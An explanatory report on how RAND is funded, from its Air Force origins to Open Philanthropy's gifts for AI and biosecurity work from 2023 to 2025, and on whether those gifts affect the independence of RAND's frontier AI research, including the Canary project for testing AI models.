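# Philanthropic funding and the independence of RAND's frontier AI research

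## RAND, Open Philanthropy and what independence means

RAND is an American nonprofit research institute that studies public policy, mostly for the US government. Since 2023 it has also received tens of millions of dollars for work on AI and biological threats from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that regards advanced AI as a possible cause of global catastrophe. Some RAND staff, and later members of Congress and journalists, asked whether the money had bought influence over RAND's research on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and, through that research, over federal policy. The answer depends a good deal on what influence means and on the terms of the funding.

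### RAND and its AI center

RAND began in 1946 as a project of the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Its name is a contraction of "research and development", according to its FAQ. Its Cold War studies of nuclear deterrence made it famous. It had nearly 2,000 employees in 2023, according to Jordan Schneider in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, his interview with RAND's president for the newsletter ChinaTalk. RAND's *Leadership* page lists seven US research divisions. Four work on defense and homeland security, one on health, and one on education, employment and infrastructure. The seventh, Global and Emerging Risks, covers AI, biotechnology and great-power rivalry. RAND also runs four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which do research for a sponsoring agency under long-term government agreements. Its graduate school, the RAND School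 of Public Policy, dates from 1970 and offers what RAND describes as the oldest and largest public policy Ph.D. program in the country.

Much of the frontier AI work happens in one center inside Global and Emerging Risks. It started as the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) under Jeff Alstott, a former White House technology official whose career SCAI outlines in a conference profile, *Jeff Alstott* (2025). On October 1, 2025, TASP merged with the Meselson Center, RAND's unit for biological threats, to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). CAST researchers study how to secure frontier AI systems, how much computing power those systems need, and how AI might help someone make a biological weapon.

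RAND writes that much of RAND CAST's research "is independently initiated and supported by donors," meaning that no client asked for it. This makes the center unusual at RAND, where federal agencies still supplied 92% of US contract and grant revenue in the year to September 2025, according to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*.

### The donors and effective altruism

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, created Open Philanthropy with GiveWell, an organization that evaluates charities, according to *RAND Corporation*, Open Philanthropy's write-up of a 2014 grant. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, many of which Good Ventures funds.

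The same gift can appear under different names in different places. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2025) records a $2.5 million award from May 2025 and describes it as an Open Philanthropy gift recommended by Luke Muehlhauser, the head of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so older records and newer donor lists name it differently. RAND's list of supporters of Global and Emerging Risks thanks Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures in separate entries, and a reader who doesn't know of their connection could easily take them for unrelated donors. The list also includes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, and older charities with other concerns, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts.

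Effective altruism, the movement that critics of these gifts most often mention, tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers at Oxford and charity analysts in the United States, who wanted to compare how much good a given sum would do in different uses. Many adherents favor malaria nets or the welfare of farm animals. Others give priority to catastrophic risks from AI and pandemics, arguing that a disaster that ended humanity would also prevent later generations from existing, and that governments spend little on preventing one. Critics object that the probabilities in such reasoning are close to guesswork, and that it draws money and attention away from harms AI already causes. They also dislike how much influence the movement gives a few rich people over public priorities. Its reputation suffered lasting damage in November 2022 from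 the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of its best-known donors. Open Philanthropy has long been among the movement's main funders, and recommended a $23.2 million grant to support the Centre for Effective Altruism. Researchers funded by Open Philanthropy do not necessarily share any of these views.

### Jason Matheny

Several of the gifts went to RAND for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend as he judged best. Matheny is an economist with a background in public health. In 2015 he became director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops advanced technology for US intelligence. He then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. From 2021 he led White House policy on technology and national security. He became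 RAND's sixth president on July 5, 2022 (RAND, 2022). He still held the post in 2026, according to a May press release (RAND, 2026) and RAND's leadership page, which has lists dated as late as July.

He was concerned about catastrophe before he joined RAND. In RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), a profile from his first summer, he named preventing technological disaster among his priorities, alongside the competitiveness of democracies and the decline of facts in public life. He hoped history would remember him for "reducing the risk of human extinction", if only by a minute fraction of a percent. This complicates the idea that money turned RAND toward AI risk, because the trustees had already hired a president who cared about the subject. The same donor had also funded his previous institute.

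### Contracts, grants and gifts

RAND receives money through contracts, grants and gifts. According to its accounts, in the year to September 2025 contracts brought in about $335 million, grants $91 million and gifts (including pledges) $97 million.

Under a contract, a client, usually a government agency, buys a study from RAND. The contract sets out the work, the timetable and the date of the final report. The client sets the question. Matheny told Schneider that "they own the question. We own the results," but that perhaps a third of the time RAND persuades a client that a different framing would serve it better. If the client isn't persuaded, its own framing stands.

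When Matheny said that RAND owns its results, he meant that no sponsor dictates what the analysis concludes. Access to the research is a separate matter. RAND's classified findings for the government go only to officials, but most of its research is unclassified and free online. A federal agency can ordinarily terminate a contract for the government's convenience and settle the costs up to that point. RAND reports that past terminations have not left it with significant unpaid costs. It still stands to lose the rest of the work, and perhaps the client.

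A grant funder supports a project it wants done but does not buy the research for its own use. Researchers usually write the proposal and the funder accepts or declines it, so both help choose the question.

The 2014 grant helped pay for a report that Vermont law required on the consequences of legalizing marijuana. State officials could find only $20,000 for it, but Beau Kilmer, co-director of RAND's Drug Policy Research Center, thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000. Other foundations had turned him down when Mark Kleiman, an academic whom Open Philanthropy already supported, put him in touch with the grantmaker. Good Ventures supplied the remaining $103,000. The legislature had already chosen the topic, but the grant determined who would write the report and how thorough it would be, since Open Philanthropy expected cheaper and probably less experienced researchers to produce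 it otherwise.

The donor cared about the outcome. It had made drug policy reform a priority and saw a chance to influence policy in Vermont and beyond. After publication, it looked through some of the press coverage and was "generally pleased with the tenor and content". This shows that the donor was interested in how the report was received, but it is not evidence that the donor influenced the findings.

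RAND kept the Vermont report and published it on its own website. Who may end a grant depends on the grant's conditions. A private funder that attaches conditions may withhold or reclaim the money until RAND has met them. According to RAND's accounts, at the end of September 2025 it had $20.4 million in conditional awards from foundations and other private bodies that it could not yet count as income.

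RAND does not owe a donor a particular study in return for a gift. The donor may leave the gift unrestricted or tie it to a field of research, a fund or a post, as RAND's *Planned Giving* explains for legacies. In accounting, a donor restriction is a limit the donor sets on the purpose or timing of spending. RAND's president may allocate a discretionary gift within any purpose the donor states. Open Philanthropy made a discretionary gift of $5.5 million, which Matheny put into a technology policy training program and a research fund on emerging technology and security. He allocated another $6 million from Open Philanthropy to TASP.

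On paper, this money comes with the fewest constraints of any RAND receives. The president and the researchers set the questions, RAND owns the results, and no client is waiting for a report. The donor also cannot easily back out, because an unconditional promise counts as RAND's income as soon as the donor makes it. In the 2023 interview, Matheny said that RAND had at least as much unconstrained funding, in absolute terms, as in its early years, and credited foundations and some unusually ambitious Pentagon projects.

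But the donor still decides whether to give again. The $6 million followed earlier support in July 2024, and a center that depends on repeated gifts has reason to consider how the donor will receive its work, even if neither side ever mentions it. The donor also chooses whom to fund. Open Philanthropy explained the $5.5 million by citing its admiration for Matheny's record at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House, and it classed the gift under potential risks from advanced AI. A donor that chooses the person and the field may get the research it wants without choosing the projects.

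People at foundations often use these words more loosely than the definitions suggest, calling all their awards grants. In RAND's accounts, a foundation's money can appear under either "contracts and grants" or "contributions", depending on the terms of the award, so anyone adding up a donor's share of RAND's income has to check both.

### Three questions about independence

People who call a study independent may mean that no outsider chose its topic, that no outsider determined its finding, or that its authors have no stake in what the government does next. People arguing about RAND often switch between these meanings, and the evidence for each is different.

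Funding has agenda influence when it affects which questions an institute studies. RAND does not deny this influence. It says its topics and questions are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests", and it uses gifts for projects too new or too urgent to attract an ordinary client. So the presence of a donor's interests in the research program proves little by itself. One would want to know what the same people would have studied without the money, and whether the donor's concerns crowded out others.

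Conclusion influence is an effect of funding on what a study finds or recommends. It is the more serious charge because it would make the research unreliable, not merely selective. RAND's *Philanthropically Supported Research* states that findings rest on evidence and so "do not necessarily reflect" what donors want. RAND's *Research Integrity* lists safeguards that include quality review, staff training, screening of projects for conflicts of interest, and mandatory disclosure. Such conflict rules are more likely to catch a researcher who owns shares in a company under study than an institute hoping for another gift. A sponsor can also affect a conclusion without editing a draft. Hiring can have this effect if a center recruits people who already share the donor's fears, and so can the wording of the question. For example, a team asked how the government should license AI models is less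 likely to report that it should not.

RAND's own statements are in tension over whether it presses its findings on government. In its answers to common questions, RAND says that it does not advocate for specific policies or political outcomes, but its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) commit its researchers to "inform and influence effective and timely solutions to important policy problems". The two statements are mostly compatible, since an analyst can testify to Congress about a study's findings without campaigning for a particular bill. Private advice to officials who are drafting a rule falls somewhere between informing and advocating. Donors have reason to care about the distinction because US tax law penalizes private foundations for funding lobbying but lets them fund nonpartisan research.

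The answers can differ within a single case. Suppose a foundation that fears powerful AI gives an institute $2 million to study whether the government should license the training of the largest models. No agency had asked for the study, and the researchers would otherwise have spent the year on hospital cyber defenses. They conclude that licensing would cost a great deal and stop few dangerous projects, and they publish this, to the foundation's disappointment. Their finding is independent, but the donor chose their topic. If they then spend months urging congressional staff to kill a licensing bill, they also become advocates, against the donor's wishes.

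## Government money and RAND's independence, 1946 to 2022

For most of RAND's history, doubts about its independence concerned the Pentagon. The agencies that bought its advice also chose most of its subjects, and at least once an agency kept a finished study from the public for almost three years. The later AI gifts can fairly be compared with that arrangement, because RAND always had powerful patrons.

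### From Douglas Aircraft to a separate nonprofit

The Army Air Forces set up Project RAND in 1946 under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company of Santa Monica, California, according to RAND's *Our History*. Their commander, General Henry "Hap" Arnold, wanted to keep scientists working on military problems after the war. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND* reports that he gave about 200 researchers wide latitude in subjects from aerodynamics to psychology. Douglas sold aircraft to the service that Project RAND advised, so a study that favored one kind of bomber over another could cost the company a sale.

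RAND separated from Douglas and became a nonprofit corporation on May 14, 1948. The Project RAND contract followed on November 1, according to a short history by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. The Ford Foundation helped the new corporation get working capital by providing an interest-free loan and guaranteeing a private bank loan. The two loans together came to $1 million, though a Philanthropy Roundtable entry gives $1 million for Ford's loan alone. The lower total matches RAND's own account as relayed by InfluenceWatch, a website of the conservative Capital Research Center that profiles policy groups. In 1952 Ford enlarged its loan so that RAND could diversify its research. Foundation money helped RAND become independent of Douglas, but nearly all its income still came from one branch of the military.

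Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, chaired RAND's board for much of the 1960s and described its dealings with the Air Force in an oral history that Columbia University Libraries (2006) put online. He said RAND generally discussed its ideas for studies with the Air Force, "so they knew what we were spending their money for". He could not recall the Air Force forbidding anything RAND proposed, but he did recall Air Force requests that didn't much interest RAND, and subjects that RAND might have liked to pursue without clearing them first.

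A chairman's memory, decades later, is weak evidence that nobody applied pressure. Researchers who know they will have to discuss an idea with the customer may also drop unwelcome ideas beforehand. Stanton said he worried that, with so many bright people in one place, somebody was bound to offend the military or Congress, and the money might stop. So he asked the Pentagon to pay a little extra on each job until RAND had saved enough to run for "a solid year without funding from government".

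RAND still fell short of that target in 2022. At the end of September it had $272 million available to spend within a year, including investments its board had set aside, according to its *Report on Financial Statements and Expenditures of Federal Awards*. Its annual expenses were $385 million, so the money would have lasted about eight and a half months. Part of the $272 million was bills that federal agencies had not yet paid.

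### The rules for federally funded research centers

RAND (2022) listed its four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) in a disclosure to Congress. Project AIR FORCE, the direct descendant of Project RAND, works for the Air Force, and the Arroyo Center works for the Army. The National Defense Research Institute serves the Defense Department as a whole, and the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center serves the Department of Homeland Security.

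The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for purchasing, sets the terms for such centers. Under *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, an FFRDC meets a special long-term research need that neither agency staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as effectively. Before creating one, an agency must check the alternatives, publish a notice inviting comment, make sure the government has people able to judge the center's work, and notify the White House science office. The head of the agency must then approve it. A 2025 rewrite, *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting*, states these steps more plainly but keeps the basic arrangement.

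The sponsoring agency signs an agreement with the organization that will run the center. *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* requires the agreement to cover the center's mission, any earnings it retains, and the division of assets if the relationship ends. It must also state whether the center may work for anyone else, and for whom. An agreement lasts at most five years, but the sponsor can renew it repeatedly. The regulation encourages long relationships because continuity attracts good staff.

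The sponsor can then give the center work without competition. Federal agencies must normally let all qualified suppliers compete for a contract, but an exception in *6.302-3* of the regulation (2025) applies when an award to a particular source is needed to establish or maintain an essential research capability at a nonprofit or an FFRDC. The work must still fit the center's purpose, mission or special competence. If an Army office wants to hire a center that it does not sponsor, AFARS, the Army's supplement to the regulation, requires the sponsor to confirm the fit in writing. In September 2021 the Air Force awarded RAND a $347 million sole-source contract for studies and analysis that runs to March 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Contract Award* (2021).

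In exchange, the center accepts restrictions that an ordinary contractor does not. It may not use its unusual access to government data, and to the confidential data of companies that supply the government, to compete with private firms. It also may not bid against them for federal work, except for contracts to run an FFRDC. It must operate "in the public interest with objectivity and independence" and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It must also be free of organizational conflicts of interest, which arise when an institution's other work or relationships could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage.

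The Defense Department's own supplement, DFARS, adds a rule about trustees. The department may not fund a center if one of the center's trustees also sits on the board of a company with a defense contract, unless the department has approved a conflict-of-interest policy for the trustees.

All these duties apply to the individual center, and RAND runs four centers alongside much other work. The ban on bidding need not cover the parent organization's other work, and the duty of disclosure covers the center's affairs "as an FFRDC". A foundation's gift to another part of RAND therefore falls outside most of these rules, unless it creates a conflict for one of the centers. Private money can also reach a center itself, because the regulation lets a sponsor allow its center to accept work from nonprofits, companies or state governments.

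The sponsor must review the center before each renewal. Under *35.017-4 Reviewing FFRDC's* (2026), the review should cover whether the need still exists, whether another source could meet it, and whether the managers run the center cost-effectively. A single item covers the center's ability to maintain its objectivity and independence, its speed of response, and its familiarity with the sponsor's needs. The head of the agency decides whether to renew. If the agency no longer needs the center and no other agency takes it over, the center closes.

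The agency that sponsors RAND's research also judges RAND's independence, even though it may be the target of a study. The regulation defines "sponsor" but not "independence", which an agency could reasonably read as protection from outside interests such as weapons makers. The rules are fairly strong against those interests, but they do much less to protect researchers from the sponsor, beyond giving them up to five years before its next decision.

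### Who paid for the research

RAND reported income of $356.2 million for fiscal 2022, which ended that September, less than three months after Matheny took over. InfluenceWatch copied the breakdown of that income from RAND's website.

| Source of income, fiscal 2022 | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense and other national security agencies | 62.1 | 17% |
| Department of Health and Human Services and related agencies | 55.7 | 16% |
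| Department of Homeland Security | 54.3 | 15% |
| Air Force | 47.4 | 13% |
| Army | 41.8 | 12% |
| Other federal agencies | 11.6 | 3% |
| Private foundations | 18.4 | 5% |
| Other nonprofits | 17.1 | 5% |
| Philanthropists | 14.2 | 4% |
| Foreign governments and international organizations | 13.6 | 4% |
| Universities | 9.0 | 3% |
| State and local governments | 4.7 | 1% |
| Companies | 4.1 | 1% |
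| Other | 2.2 | 1% |

Federal agencies supplied $272.9 million of this, or 77%. Defense, homeland security and other national security agencies accounted for 58%. But no single row of the table exceeds 17%, a change from Stanton's day, when offending the Air Force could have closed RAND. By 2022 an angry agency could seriously damage one center while the others carried on, though Congress or a president could still hurt all of them at once.

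RAND's audited total for the same year was $356.5 million. It is close to the other figure only by coincidence, because it includes a net investment loss of $42 million. Contracts and grants alone brought in $382.3 million. The auditors' report also gives a federal share of 87%, but this is a share of US contracts and grants only, excluding gifts and foreign income.

The Center for International Policy, a Washington research group critical of military spending, found that RAND received $1.029 billion from the US government and defense contractors between 2014 and 2019. About $392 million came from the Office of the Secretary of Defense and other national security agencies, $281 million from the Air Force, $246 million from the Army and $110 million from Homeland Security. One table in the study gives the total as $1.209 billion, apparently with two digits swapped, since the agency figures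 add up to the lower number. RAND received about 95% of the government and contractor money that the group found at fifty leading American think tanks. The Center for a New American Security came second with $8.9 million.

The comparison is a little unfair to RAND, which sells research under contract, while many of the others rely mainly on donations. The total also leaves out money from the health agencies, so it understates RAND's federal income. Even so, anyone concerned about think tanks depending on funders with a stake in their subject had reason to worry about RAND long before any donor mentioned AI.

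### When the government objected

In 1958 Congress took offense at a book by Paul Kecskemeti, a RAND sociologist, much as Stanton later feared it might. *Strategic Surrender* examined how France, Italy, Germany and Japan surrendered in the Second World War. A newspaper story led some senators to believe that the Pentagon was paying for plans for an American surrender. The Senate voted 88 to 2 to forbid federal spending on any such plan, and the ban became law. RAND did not withdraw the book, which had nothing to do with an American surrender. The episode did RAND little harm, but it shows how quickly the people who control the money could put a subject off limits because of a misreading.

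A more serious case involved a study the Army commissioned from RAND to assess the planning for the occupation of Iraq. In the summer of 2005, after 18 months of research, RAND delivered *Rebuilding Iraq* in a secret version and an unclassified one, which the researchers hoped would contribute to public debate. The study found fault with President Bush, Condoleezza Rice, Donald Rumsfeld's Pentagon, Colin Powell's State Department and the military command under General Tommy Franks. The Army kept both versions to itself. The public learned of the study in February 2008, when Michael Gordon reported on it in the New York Times. Mother Jones's *Army Buried Iraq Post-War Planning Study* (2008) summarized his story.

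The Army told the Times that RAND had taken a broader perspective "than desired or chartered by the Army", and that some recommendations lay outside the Army's purview and were of limited use to it. A Pentagon official who asked not to be named said the reason was that Army leaders did not want more friction with Rumsfeld, a comment that Talking Points Memo's *Today's Must Read* also quoted. Both explanations could be true. Army regulations barred officials from withholding an analysis because it criticized the Army, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Reconstruction disaster* (2008). But many of the people criticized in this study were the Army's superiors, and the regulation did not obviously protect a study that embarrassed them.

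RAND had prepared a public version but did not publish it because the Army objected. The report came out on June 30, 2008, when Small Wars Journal added it to *Occupation Plan for Iraq Faulted in Army History* (2008), a post about the Army's own history of the occupation. By then the study was almost three years old, and Rumsfeld had left office. The Times story may have hastened the release, though the Army could have had other reasons.

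There is no sign that the Army changed RAND's findings. The criticism reached the Army intact, and the public eventually read it. On whether clients influence its conclusions, the case counts in RAND's favor, since its researchers told a major client things that the client badly wanted to keep quiet. Matheny later said that clients own the question and RAND owns the results, but that doesn't quite describe what happened, because the Army used its ownership of the question to justify withholding the results. Voters and most of Congress could not use the taxpayer-funded study for three years of the war.

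Two episodes in sixty years are weak evidence of how often such things happened. An unclassified study became a scandal because a reporter obtained it, and the public would not know about a similar study that nobody leaked. Classified work is even harder to check. The Iraq case does show that a government sponsor could hold back a finished report. The donor of a discretionary gift ordinarily cannot do this, though either can decline to pay for the next study.

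### Philanthropy before Matheny

RAND took private money throughout these years, mostly in small amounts. In July 2014, Good Ventures gave $103,000 for the Vermont marijuana study, less than 0.04% of RAND's revenue that year. The award came about a month after the grantmaker first heard of the opportunity. Most of the work was to be a review, written for legislators, of experience in Colorado, Washington State and Uruguay. The donor had come to believe that how a state legalizes a drug matters as well as whether it does, but that view does not determine what a report should recommend.

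Open Philanthropy said openly that it thought RAND's rates were fairly high and that it worried about concentrating its early criminal justice grants in a "small, close-knit researcher community". Mark Kleiman, the grantee who made the introduction, often wrote papers with Beau Kilmer, who led the RAND study. Foundations commonly find good people through such connections, but this also means that a funder's existing circle influences who gets the next grant, even if no one discusses the research's conclusions.

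By 2020 RAND wanted much more private money. *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners*, an article from that August, reported that RAND received $9.9 million in contributions and $21 million from foundations, out of $357 million in revenue. Under Michael Rich, Matheny's predecessor, RAND had just launched a campaign called Tomorrow Demands Today to raise $400 million, about forty times its annual contributions, and had already raised $143 million. The largest gift mentioned in the article was $10 million for the graduate school from the family of Frank Carlucci, a former secretary of defense.

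Some of these donors had views or interests of their own. The Charles Koch Institute, part of a network that had long argued for fewer military commitments abroad, gave $2.9 million for a RAND center on American grand strategy. Three donors gave $1 million for research on what RAND calls Truth Decay, the declining role of facts in public life. According to InfluenceWatch, State Farm had given more than $10 million over the years and Allstate more than $5 million, and ExxonMobil and Pfizer were among the donors of $1 million or more. Donors with a cause could therefore already fund a RAND center in their field before Open Philanthropy began doing so on a larger scale.

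Foundation money did not reliably produce findings that the foundation liked. In 2018 RAND published an evaluation, more than 500 pages long, of a program to improve teaching. The Gates Foundation had backed the program and paid for the evaluation. RAND found that the program had failed to raise graduation rates, make teachers more effective or keep the best ones in their jobs. This is a stronger test of independence than the Vermont study, because RAND published a result that embarrassed its funder. But a study of how governments should prepare for a technology that does not yet exist leaves more room for judgment, and so for a funder's assumptions, than an evaluation with measurable outcomes such as graduation rates.

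Contributions to RAND reached $16.1 million in fiscal 2021 and fell to $14.8 million in fiscal 2022. Its conditional awards from private funders rose from $23.9 million at the end of September 2021 to $51.2 million a year later. Most of the later amount was for specific research.

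## Open Philanthropy's gifts and their share of RAND's income, 2023 to 2026

Open Philanthropy's first AI gift to RAND came in April 2023, nine months after Matheny became president. By September 2025, Open Philanthropy had committed $42 million to RAND for AI work, in seven awards, and another $14 million for biosecurity. Its earlier grant for the Vermont marijuana study was $103,000. Gifts as large as the recent ones can build up a research center quickly, but RAND as a whole took in more than $500 million a year, and most of the private money it recorded in fiscal 2025 cannot be traced to these gifts.

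### The gifts

The purposes in this table are the ones that Open Philanthropy published, in most cases after Matheny had chosen them.

| Date | Sum | Stated purpose | Who chose the use | Recommended by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training program; research fund on emerging technology and security | Matheny | Luke Muehlhauser |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training program; research fund; RAND's graduate school; new center for China studies | Matheny | Luke Muehlhauser |
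| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training program; research fund | Matheny | Luke Muehlhauser |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Matheny | Not identified |
| August 2024 | $6 million | RAND's AI center, then called TASP | Matheny | Trevor Levin |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training program; research fund; graduate school; China center | Matheny | Luke Muehlhauser |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a project to test AI models | Tied to the project | Not identified |
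| By May 2024 | $14 million | Biosecurity research, pandemic preparedness and training | Matheny | Andrew Snyder-Beattie |

Muehlhauser recommended $21 million, exactly half of the AI money. Levin works on Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, and Snyder-Beattie leads its biosecurity work. No gift after September 2025 is known, but foundations' tax returns appear long after the payments, so a 2026 gift could easily have gone unnoticed.

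The date of the biosecurity gift is uncertain. Open Philanthropy had listed it by May 2024. The best evidence for an earlier date is a $10 million payment from Good Ventures, listed under 2023 in Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a compilation of donors' tax returns. The payment matches none of the AI gifts and was probably the first installment of the biosecurity gift.

Grantable lists nine payments from Good Ventures to RAND, totaling $39.3 million. Five of them exactly match AI gifts: $10.5 million, $5.5 million, $5 million and two of $2.5 million. The $6 million gift to the AI center does not appear as a single payment. Good Ventures may have paid it in installments, or the money may have come from another donor that Open Philanthropy advises. Two payments of $666,667 match nothing in the table. Each is a third of $2 million, so they could be parts of a larger award.

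Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation*, another compilation, lists payments to RAND of $2.5 million and $2 million under 2026. Its dates look unreliable because it also lists a grant for a winter 2024–25 training cohort under 2026. The two payments may be new or may duplicate ones on Grantable's list.

Good Ventures described all these payments as "general support" in its returns. The returns do not show that Open Philanthropy had classed the money under risks from advanced AI or pandemics.

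Good Ventures held $7.9 billion in assets in June 2024 and disbursed $377 million for charity in the preceding year, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. It could stop funding RAND without much disruption to its own plans, but the AI center would have to find other money for salaries.

### Discretion and renewal

Matheny had discretion over $46 million of the $56 million and seems to have used it fairly freely. Open Philanthropy counted the whole October 2023 gift as funding for work on AI risk, yet Matheny put part of it into the graduate school and part into a center for China studies. The center might well study Chinese AI, but a donor that cared only about AI risk would probably have funded something else first.

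The uses also became more predictable with each gift. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy could rely only on Matheny's record and whatever he had told its staff. By October it could see what he had done with the first gift. Open Philanthropy named the training program and the research fund again when it described the $2.5 million gift of 2024, and the uses listed for the May 2025 gift are the same four as in October 2023. By giving again for the same purposes, a donor in effect approves them, even if the terms still leave every choice to the president.

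Between April 2023 and September 2025, Open Philanthropy made a new AI award to RAND about every five months. A federal agency, by comparison, may go five years between reviews of the RAND center it sponsors. Frequent awards give a donor more chances to express its preferences and the recipient more reason to guess at them. But Open Philanthropy may have made awards this often only because it was pleased and different officers had separate budgets. The published descriptions of the discretionary gifts mention no milestones or required reports, though the signed agreements could contain some.

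Open Philanthropy's $6 million gift of August 2024 is the only one that Matheny is recorded as allocating entirely to the AI center. At RAND's average cost per employee in fiscal 2025, including overhead, it would pay for roughly twenty people for a year. If Open Philanthropy did not renew the gift, RAND as a whole would hardly be affected, but roughly twenty researchers would need a new sponsor. Any pressure to please the donor would therefore probably have been stronger inside the center than in the president's office.

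A donor's influence is harder for outsiders to check when its money pays for a training program than when it pays for research. Outsiders can read and criticize the studies that a research fund supports. A training program's effects depend on whom RAND selects and where they go afterward, so a donor can influence a field through the program without influencing any particular report.

### Canary

The September 2025 award is tied to Canary, a collaboration between RAND and METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR is responsible for measuring how well models can act on their own, and RAND mainly for assessing how people might misuse them, for example to develop a biological weapon. According to The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024), the partners hope that by 2027 any new AI system will be able to undergo rigorous safety evaluation before release. They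 plan to develop better tests, run them on new systems and share the results with policymakers.

The Audacious Project is a group of funders, housed at the conference organization TED, that selects a set of large projects each year. Its members include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation. METR reported in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024) that the group had raised about $38 million for Canary, of which about $17 million would support METR's work. That leaves about $21 million for RAND.

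Open Philanthropy's $10 million came eleven months later, and it is unclear whether that money is part of the $38 million. If it is, Open Philanthropy supplied nearly half of RAND's share. If it is separate, RAND has about $31 million for Canary, a third of it from Open Philanthropy. Either way, Canary accounts for a large part of RAND's known philanthropic money for AI.

RAND's *Canary* credits The Audacious Project and says that RAND's "discretionary research funds" support related work. It does not mention Open Philanthropy, but some of the discretionary money may have come from Open Philanthropy, since Matheny put parts of several of its gifts into a research fund. Grantable lists a $333,334 payment for Project Canary from a smaller backer, the High Tide Foundation. The payment looks like the first third of a $1 million pledge.

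A project award fixes the subject in advance, so RAND may not move the money to China studies or scholarships even if work there seems more useful. Canary is also based on the view that independent experts should test powerful models for dangerous capabilities before companies release them, which not everyone in AI policy accepts. The results are not fixed in advance, since a test can show that a model gives a would-be attacker very little help. The Audacious Project describes both partners' research as "independent of political and commercial pressures" but does not mention pressure from donors.

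Canary may in one respect give researchers more protection than the discretionary gifts do. Its three years of promised money postpone the question of renewal until 2028, whereas a center funded by annual gifts faces that question every year. This protection depends on the promise being unconditional. If the later payments depend on milestones, the donor can exert influence each time a payment is due.

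### Contributions in fiscal 2024 and 2025

Gifts to RAND, listed as "contributions" in its audited accounts, almost tripled in fiscal 2025, while revenue from contracts and grants hardly changed. RAND's fiscal year runs from October to September, so the October 2023 gift belongs to fiscal 2024. The last three rows compare the accounts with Open Philanthropy's AI gifts, sorted into fiscal years by award date.

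| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and grants | $426.5 million | $426.2 million |
| Contributions | $32.7 million | $96.7 million |
| Investment income and gains | $49.2 million | $30.1 million |
| Other income | $2.3 million | $2.7 million |
| Total revenue | $510.7 million | $555.7 million |
| Contributions as a share of total revenue | 6% | 17% |
| Open Philanthropy's listed AI gifts | $24.0 million | $12.5 million |
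| Those gifts as a share of contributions | 73% | 13% |
| Those gifts as a share of total revenue | 5% | 2% |

Without the investment gains, which depend on the markets, contributions made up 7% of revenue in fiscal 2024 and 18% in fiscal 2025.

Open Philanthropy seems to have supplied most of RAND's gift income in fiscal 2024. The 73% figure is an estimate because it compares Open Philanthropy's list of awards with RAND's accounts. If the biosecurity gift also fell in that year, Open Philanthropy's awards would total $38 million, more than RAND recorded from all donors combined. So either the biosecurity gift dates from before October 2023, or RAND recorded some of the money in another year or on another line. Even so, Open Philanthropy was very likely RAND's largest donor that year.

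The following year, contributions rose by $64 million while Open Philanthropy's listed AI gifts fell by almost half, so the same comparison gives the opposite result. Published records do not support using the jump to 17% of revenue as a measure of RAND's dependence on AI donors.

Gifts also did not displace government funding. The federal share of RAND's US contract and grant revenue rose from 89% to 92% in fiscal 2025. RAND spent $323 million under federal awards that year, according to its *Uniform Guidance Supplementary Financial Report* (2026), which its auditors prepare for the government. The Department of Homeland Security accounted for $56.7 million of this, more than Open Philanthropy committed to RAND for AI over two and a half years.

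RAND counts unconditional promises as income at once, which also affects the totals. If the $10 million for Canary was unconditional, all of it, less a discount for later payments, entered the accounts for fiscal 2025, although RAND will spend it over three years. If it was conditional, RAND may not have counted any of it yet. In that case, Canary money could be among RAND's uncounted conditional awards from private funders, which rose from $11.7 million to $20.4 million during the year, or among the payments received in advance on such awards, which rose from $2.7 million to $9.8 million.

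Part of the surge in contributions may reflect a change in how RAND classified private money, since it records some foundation grants as contracts and grants. Contracts and grants with donor restrictions fell from $20.5 million to $2.1 million in the year that contributions jumped. The two categories combined rose 86%, from $53.2 million to $98.8 million, while contributions alone rose almost 200%.

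The donated money RAND could spend grew more slowly than the gifts it recorded. Unrestricted contributions, together with restricted ones whose conditions of use RAND had met, rose from $33.4 million in fiscal 2024 to $69.6 million in fiscal 2025, when they made up about 13% of the revenue available for operations. This figure is probably the better measure of how much of RAND's current work depends on donors.

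### The unidentified donors of fiscal 2025

About $84 million of RAND's fiscal 2025 contributions came from sources other than Open Philanthropy's AI gifts. The Audacious Project's money for Canary might account for as much as $21 million of that, if RAND booked all of it as contributions that year and none of it overlaps with Open Philanthropy's $10 million. That would still leave at least $63 million not traced to any AI donor.

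At the end of September 2025, RAND had $51.3 million in unpaid pledges, before discounts. One unnamed donor owed about $35 million of this, or about 68%. A year earlier, two donors together owed about 57% of the $28.1 million in unpaid pledges.

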